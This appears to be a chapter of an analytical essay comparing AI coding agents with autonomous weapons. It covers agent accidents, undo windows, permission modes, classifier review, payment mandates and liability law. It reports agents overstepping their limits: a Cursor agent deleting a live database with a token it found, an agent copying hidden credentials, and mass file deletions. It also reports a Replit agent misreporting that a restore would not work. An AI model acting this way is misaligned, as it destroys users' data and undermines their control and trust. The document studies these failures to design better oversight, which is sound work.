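One of the best-documented agent accidents of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, recounts what followed. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one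 in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and a single call deleted it along with its backups in nine seconds.

The four stages fit this case reasonably well. The agent had found a volume but misidentified it as one that only the staging environment used. Its search for a token resembles terminal guidance, because it had already decided on the deletion and was looking for a way to carry it out. The commitment was the call to Railway's programming interface, which at that time deleted volumes immediately. Railway let users reverse the same deletion for 48 hours if they made it on the website.

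But the stages leave out the fact that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Checking the volume more carefully would have prevented the disaster, though it would not explain why the agent responded to a login problem by deleting something.

The evidence about the agent's reasons is weak. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated a long apology that said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns and can be inclined to please the user. The apology may be accurate, but the record of the command is much better evidence of what happened.

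Crane blamed Cursor because neither its advertised safeguards nor the project's written rules had stopped the deletion. He blamed Railway because its interface had not asked for confirmation. He also contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, arguing that the interface had carried out a valid request but conceding that it should have offered an undo. Railway then added the 48-hour window to that interface as well. Crane also wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds and admitted that the website did not make it obvious which to choose.

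Railway eventually recovered the data, but by then Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails as customers arrived to collect cars.

Railway was accountable in the sense that it explained itself publicly and repaired the fault. Whether anyone was liable is unclear. Blame is harder to divide, but Railway probably deserves much of it, because it knew that people need time to reverse a deletion and gave that time only to website users. PocketOS let an agent work where it could read a powerful token, though Crane's ignorance of the token's power is a partial excuse. The agent's apology settled none of this, because nobody can discipline an agent or collect damages from it.

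Companies don't always accept the blame. One of Amazon's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment and caused a 13-hour outage in the company's cloud service, which Amazon attributed to human error, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*. That explanation could be fair, or it could be an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, depending on who decided what the employee and the tool were allowed to do.

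### Where the comparison fails

A strike on one target usually has one commitment, while an agent's task can contain dozens. Suppose that each irreversible call has a 1% chance of affecting the wrong object, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in 50 calls is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A user who approves the whole task may not realise how many of these calls it includes. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer describes carelessly replying "yeah go ahead" to a proposed clean-up of working copies of a project. The agent had needed a "force" option to remove the first copy, whose folder was already missing. Keeping that option for all the others switched off the software's normal refusal to delete unsaved work, and several half-finished features were lost.

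An agent also has far more possible actions than a munition. The designers of a homing missile can list nearly everything it can do, so the main uncertainty is which object it will hit. Claude Code can run any command its user could type, so both the object and the action are uncertain, and a list of permitted targets covers only the object.

An agent can also set intermediate goals, as the one at PocketOS did. In another case from the GPT-5.6 system card, a user asked the agent to keep a data-processing job running. The job could not read its files, so the agent searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had authorised the goal but not this method. A munition does not choose to attack something as a way of solving another problem. In this respect an agent is more like a junior officer with a mission, except that an officer can be disciplined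 and may well consider that before acting.

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than the model before it, though still rarely. Newer models seem better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. A lower rate helps less if users respond by giving agents more tasks.

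The harm is usually much smaller than in war. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies those incidents as economic or property damage. Money can repair most such damage, so it is reasonable to tolerate errors from a coding agent that would be intolerable in a weapon. It would be a mistake to extend that tolerance to an agent with access to a hospital's medication records, even if its loop worked the same way.

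### What an undo changes

Most of an agent's steps can also be undone, and this difference from an engagement matters most for deciding when a person should intervene. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic notes that Claude Code cannot do this for changes to databases and other remote systems.

An incident at a software company in August shows why it matters that an agent's actions can be undone. Karakun (2026) describes how Claude Code removed 151 files from one shared code repository and 723 from another without checking what it was about to submit. Every command reported success, but this showed only that the commands had run, not that the changes were right, much as a drone's hit rate doesn't show whether it hit the right targets. The agent could restore all the files because the repositories kept their earlier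 versions.

When a deletion is immediate and permanent, a person has to check it before the agent makes the call. A 48-hour undo window delays the commitment until the window closes. Until then people have a veto. They can review the deletion and reverse it, but the data is lost for good if nobody acts. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had about a minute to judge what was on their screen, while two days gives people a far more realistic chance to notice a mistake.

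The undo helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. In the database example, the European shop would stop working at once, and somebody would probably restore the database that afternoon. The company would lose only the sales it missed before then. But suppose the agent had deleted an archive that an accountant opens once every 91 days. The chance that the accountant opens it during the two-day undo window is 2 ÷ 91, or about 2%, so the undo would almost certainly expire unused.

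| Action | Can anyone undo it? | When a person's check matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Yes, from a saved version | Afterwards, when reading the changes |
| Deleting a busy database with a 48-hour undo | Yes, and users will soon complain | During the 48 hours |
| Deleting a rarely used archive with the same undo | Yes, but probably nobody will notice in time | Before the call |
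| Deleting a database that has no backup | No | Before the call |
| Emailing customer records to the wrong address | No | Before the call |

Sorting actions this way also makes careful approval practical. Suppose a task involves 300 calls, five of which are irreversible. Reviewing every call for 20 seconds would take 100 minutes, and the reviewer's attention would probably fade long before the end. Reviewing only the five irreversible calls, for three minutes each, would take 15 minutes and give the reviewer time to check what is in the database.

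It is hard to know which five. The wording of a request is a poor guide. OpenAI warned about an earlier coding model that a phrase like "clean the folder" can conceal a command that destroys data. The purpose of a command can also mislead. In July 2026 several users lost files when GPT-5.6 tried to set up a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting that points to a user's personal files, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Willison (2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding-agent team, who said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without protections. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the team's head called the behaviour undesirable even for users who had chosen that mode.

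An agent may also be wrong about what can be reversed. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

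Lemkin's agent made a less dangerous error than wrongly reporting a working backup, which could persuade a user to approve a permanent loss. Database operators can check that a backup works by restoring it before they give an agent access to the database. They also decide how often backups run and how long changes can be undone. Those choices, made well before anyone types an instruction, determine how much harm a wrong identification will do.

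## Permission frameworks for AI agents

A permission framework specifies which actions an agent may take without asking, which need a person's approval, and which are forbidden. When the developer in the earlier example told an agent to "remove the old test databases", the framework determined whether anyone would see the name orders-test-eu before the agent deleted that database, which held the live orders.

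Four questions from the discussion of weapons also apply to permissions for AI agents. Does the approval specify a particular object, or only a kind of object? Does the approver know enough to notice a mistake? Can somebody still stop the action? Will there be a record of who approved what?

### Approving each action

Under the oldest design, a person must approve every step that could change something. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the "untrusted" setting in Codex lets the agent run only read operations known to be safe without asking, and requires approval for commands that could alter data.

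This design makes clear what is being approved because the prompt shows the exact command, but the approver may not understand what the command would do. For example, a request to delete orders-test-eu would need to show the time of the latest order, because the name is misleading.

Some approval prompts depend on what a tool's maker has declared. Codex always asks the user before calling a connected app's tool if the maker has labelled the call destructive. If the maker carelessly leaves off the label, the user loses that guarantee and may never know.

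The default when nobody answers also matters. When newer versions of Claude Code detect a command that would delete something critical, such as the user's whole home folder, the terminal may show a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the time runs out, the program blocks the command and the agent carries on with other work. Patriot's automatic mode had the opposite default and fired unless somebody objected. For a deletion, blocking is the better default because a delay does little harm.

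### Rules set in advance

Users can avoid repeated prompts by writing rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt first. According to OpenAI, Codex has similar rules that match commands by their opening words.

An allow rule works much like a target profile. The person who writes it describes a kind of command without knowing which later commands will match, or when. A rule that allows one particular test command is unlikely to have surprising results, but one that allows anything run through Python permits nearly everything. Anthropic evidently sees the danger, because Claude Code suspends such broad allow rules and keeps the narrow ones in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions.

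Vague deny rules are much less risky than vague allow rules, because a deny rule that matches too much wastes a few minutes, while an overly broad allow rule may cause a company to lose its data. Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks.

A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push". In auto mode, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But the program doesn't store the limit as a rule, so it can be lost if the program summarizes the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

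### Approving a plan

In plan mode, the user gives one larger approval, for a whole plan. Claude Code reads files, explores the project and writes the plan, and it normally cannot edit the project's source until the user approves. The user can also send the plan back or rewrite it in a text editor.

A plan shows the approver the purpose more clearly than 40 separate prompts would. If the plan named the three databases and gave the date of the last order in each, the developer could check the whole job in a minute. If it only included the phrase "remove unused test databases", approving it would be closer to activating a munition over an area.

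Approving the plan then switches the session to another permission mode, and the user can choose to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. The agent may do whatever that mode's rules allow, even if the plan doesn't include it. An agent that is blocked partway through, as at PocketOS, may need to do something outside the plan, and it would be sensible to require a new approval at that point.

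### A second model as the approver

In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to switch the mode on when it launched in early 2026. In newer versions it is the default for interactive terminal sessions, so the classifier may be approving actions for users who have never opened the settings.

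Reads and most edits in the project folder go through without the classifier's review. By default, the classifier blocks many other actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. In the example, the developer asked for the removal of "old test databases" without naming orders-test-eu, so the classifier should block the deletion under the last rule.

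The user can lift many of these blocks by stating an approval, but must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't identify which branch of the project the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. These limits come close to requiring a person to choose the target, and they are the best feature of the design.

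A less obvious weakness is that, in the reviews Claude Code itself requests, the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands. It receives the user's messages, the commands and the project's instructions, but Anthropic removes the results so that text in a file or web page can't mislead it. The classifier can therefore check whether the developer named orders-test-eu, but it has little evidence of whether the database is really a test. If the agent had looked up the latest order and found one from five minutes ago, which could suggest a live database, the classifier would not receive that fact.

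Codex has a similar arrangement. In mid-2026 it still sent approval requests to the user by default, but a setting could send them to a reviewer, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as another Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer considers only actions that already need approval. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk ones need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer rejects critical-risk ones. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run.

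### Limits on scope, money and time

A person can limit what an agent can affect instead of approving its actions. By default, Codex running on a user's own computer can write only in the current project and a few temporary folders, and it has no network access. It works within those limits without asking for approval. Even if an agent badly misreads a request, it can't delete a company database it can't reach.

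*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way to carry such limits across the internet. It extends existing login standards so that an agent presents three linked credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent and state what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service could then check the agent's authority and record on whose behalf it acted. A credential limited to managing web domains would have stopped the agent at PocketOS if Railway had enforced the limit.

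Spending limits cap the loss, but the cap can be higher than it looks. If a manager lets an agent spend up to $50 per purchase, make up to 20 purchases a day and run for 30 days, the agent can spend $50 × 20 × 30 = $30,000. A manager who thinks of this as a $50 decision has accepted a much larger risk, so the framework should show the total.

Time limits matter most for agents that run continuously. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, required every scope of autonomy to include a shutdown timer or something similar. When the timer ran out, the agent had to stop incurring costs and side effects unless an authorised person extended it. In September 2026 OpenAI described agents called dots, which look for work to do across a user's apps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set the goals and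 define what a dot may do on its own. Old permissions are dangerous with such an agent because the user may have forgotten giving them.

### Side effects in the October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as one reason that OpenAI's models now take "more consequential actions in the world" and so need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

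The rule closest to the database case concerns side effects. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with August's, reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission for a side effect that would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what ordinary social norms allow. Where it matters, the model should tell the user about trade-offs between cost, speed and quality.

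This rule used to be at the "Root" level, which no instruction can override. It is now at the "User" level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but relays an AI model's response that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

The new level seems right for losses that fall on the user. A developer should be able to order an agent to wipe a machine. The case is weaker when somebody else bears the loss, as when an agent deletes a colleague's job on a shared computer. The user can't consent on the colleague's behalf, so other parts of the Spec would have to protect the colleague.

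Two additions to the Spec strengthen the power to stop an agent. A new Root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, even when it is confident that they are wrong. Another passage bars it from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Deny rules and missing credentials restrict an agent regardless of how well the model has learned the Spec.

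### Signing for a cart or an intent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is a shared set of technical rules that lets AI agents pay for things. It applies the distinction between a chosen target and a target profile to shopping. It relies on "mandates", digital statements that the user signs cryptographically so that any later change can be detected.

With a cart mandate, the agent assembles a purchase, and the user, who is present, sees the exact items and price and signs for them. This resembles variant A, where the officer chose one radar. If the agent or the shop later substitutes a different item, the signature no longer matches the purchase.

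With an intent mandate, the user signs in advance for any purchase that meets certain conditions, such as "any direct flight under $400", and may be asleep when the agent buys. The user is like the person who activates the munition in variant D, because the mandate serves as the profile and the first flight that matches it triggers the purchase.

Suppose 12 direct flights on the chosen day cost under $400, but the user would reject five of them because two use an airport 90 kilometres from the city and three others leave before six in the morning. An agent that picked at random among the 12 would buy an unwanted flight 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 42% of the time. One that picked the cheapest might do worse, since awkward flights tend to be cheap. Adding two conditions, the airport and an earliest departure time, would remove all five.

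The protocol as first published lets an intent mandate name permitted sellers or products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date. The mandate can also require the user to confirm the final cart, so that the user is again choosing one specific object. These limits resemble the ICRC's limits on target, area and time. A bad match does far less harm here, though, and a refundable ticket gives the user something like Railway's 48-hour undo.

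Signed mandates also help in a dispute. If the agent bought a flight for $430, the mandate would show that it had exceeded its authority. If it bought the six o'clock flight for $390, the mandate would show that the user had authorised that kind of purchase, but not whether the user had thought about departure times.

Here is how the designs answer the four questions:

| Design | Does approval fix the object? | Is the approver informed? | Can someone stop the action? | What does the record show? |
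|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Yes | Only if the prompt shows more than a name | Yes, before it runs | Each decision, if the logs survive |
| Allow rule | No, it describes a kind of command | About the rule, not the later action | Only by interrupting in time | The rule that matched |
| Plan approval | Only if the plan names the object | Often well, about the purpose | Yes before approval, then by interrupting | The plan and what followed |
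| Review by a second model | Often, when the user has to name it | The model lacks some evidence | Yes, before it runs | The model's verdict, perhaps with a reason |
| Limits on scope, money or time | No | About the largest loss, if someone adds it up | Yes, when the limit is reached | The authority given |
| Signed cart | Yes | Usually, since the user sees items and price | Before signing, later by refund | A signature on the exact purchase |
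| Signed intent | No, unless it requires a final confirmation | About the conditions only | Before the purchase, later by refund | A signature on the conditions |

The last column needs a qualification for Codex, which can export a record of each tool decision that identifies whether the user or a configuration setting approved it. Such a record would show whether anyone had looked, which was hard to establish at Minab. But the export is off by default, and even when it is on, Codex omits the text of the user's request unless someone changes another setting. OpenAI uses its own Codex logs to reconstruct incidents from the original request, the approval decisions and the results. A small retailer that kept the defaults might have much less information for doing this.

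### Roles for the user and for the organisation

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the part the user plays:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something the user has marked as risky.
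5. An observer watches and can shut the agent down.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have an operator. This distinction is useful because people often assume that a better model must get more freedom. The paper also proposes certificates in which an outside body would state an agent's level of autonomy.

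A certificate for the whole agent would have the same problem as the label "in the loop" has for weapons, because it would cover actions under different degrees of human control. A coding agent's user can be an observer while it edits files, an approver when it deploys them and an operator when it touches customer data. The scale works better when applied to one type of action at a time. It also does not measure whether an approver can recognise a bad proposal.

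Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the government in January 2026, addresses that second problem. The voluntary framework asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, implement technical controls, and give end users the information and training they need. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks on whether human oversight still works. Those checks are the most valuable part. A company could run them by planting errors for reviewers to catch, as a commander could with targeting staff.

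Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity and records. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents. The same month, a NIST cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, give them authority and log what they do. The request covers many of the same topics as the proposal by South and colleagues. Such standards could establish which agent used which permission, but an approver's judgement is much harder to standardise.

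### How people use approvals

In explaining how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept about 93% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

That may be right, but as with the officer who approves strikes, an acceptance rate doesn't show how many bad proposals got through.

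A second Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), provides better evidence. The researchers analysed usage data from Claude Code and nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. They used Claude to classify the content so that people would not read customers' conversations.

New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

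Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. People who reach 750 sessions are a selected group and may have been more confident from the start. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a prompt instead. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, while 17% came from people who found it slow or excessive.

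The tool calls from other companies' agents give a rough idea of how often approval matters most. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A task of 300 calls would then include two or three irreversible ones, about half the number assumed in the earlier example. The real number will vary widely with the type of work, and a model that reads only the call may be unable to determine whether a backup exists.

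### Frequent prompts or supervision

The argument against frequent prompts is that people start approving them without thinking. The radiation-machine operators who pressed P all day had stopped deciding anything, and a developer who approves 93 of every 100 prompts could easily slip into the same habit. A single command is also hard to judge without its context. A developer who watches the work as a whole may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which no individual prompt would show.

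Interrupting an agent works only if somebody acts quickly enough. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in October 2025, and few people watch a screen for that long. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even an attentive supervisor would probably have needed to spot the danger earlier, when the agent began looking for a token.

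The study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is useful when the model is unsure, but an agent that confidently mistakes a live database for a test one has no reason to ask. Anthropic's documentation also says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If the agent's questions are part of its supervision, this default setting removes some of that supervision.

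A second model doesn't tire, though it makes mistakes of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The base-rate problem returns as well. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous:

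Dangerous actions blocked: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

Ordinary actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

Share of blocks that are right: 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

About five blocks in six would be false alarms, so users could get into the habit of approving blocked actions without thinking. Requiring the user to name the exact action and its danger is a good defence against that, because a reflexive "yes" doesn't clear the block.

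The case against frequent prompts is persuasive for steps that anyone can undo, and supervision suits those. Supervision alone is too weak for irreversible steps, so a person should approve acting on the particular object beforehand, with evidence beyond its name. Approval works better when reversible steps don't require it, because an approver who has seen 300 trivial prompts will probably treat the one about orders-test-eu as trivial too.

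### Who answers in law

American contract law dealt with automated agents long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Under the federal E-Sign Act, a contract is not void merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

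Having been asleep is therefore no excuse for the traveller with the intent mandate. A $390 booking that met the conditions would probably bind the traveller. Attribution would be harder for a $430 booking, and the signed limit would be the main evidence.

The 1999 act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the individual reports it promptly and returns what they received. The rule protects someone who mistypes an order on a website. It is poorly suited to mistakes made by the buyer's own agent, which are likely to become common.

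The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Software therefore can't be a party to an agency relationship, and calling it an "AI agent" gives it no legal standing.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a customer sued the retailer over a lost order, the company couldn't argue that its agent had acted autonomously. The ICRC's approach would likewise rule out the excuse that a munition had picked its own target.

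AB 316 doesn't make the retailer automatically liable. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law also doesn't divide the loss among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that used it. The PocketOS dispute between Crane, Cursor and Railway would have looked much the same under AB 316.

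Providers can try to settle in advance who is responsible. When a user first starts an interactive Claude Code session with permission checks bypassed, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once the user accepts, the dialog normally doesn't appear in later sessions. Champagne and Tonkens suggested a similar "blank check" for generals, but here the user signs it, and the user has far less power over how the model behaves. The user's acceptance may affect a dispute with Anthropic, but it doesn't bind a customer who never saw the dialog.

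The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal still in discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The reach of this liability would depend largely on who counts as a third party. In a case like PocketOS, the rental firms that lost their bookings might qualify, but the company that ran the agent might not.
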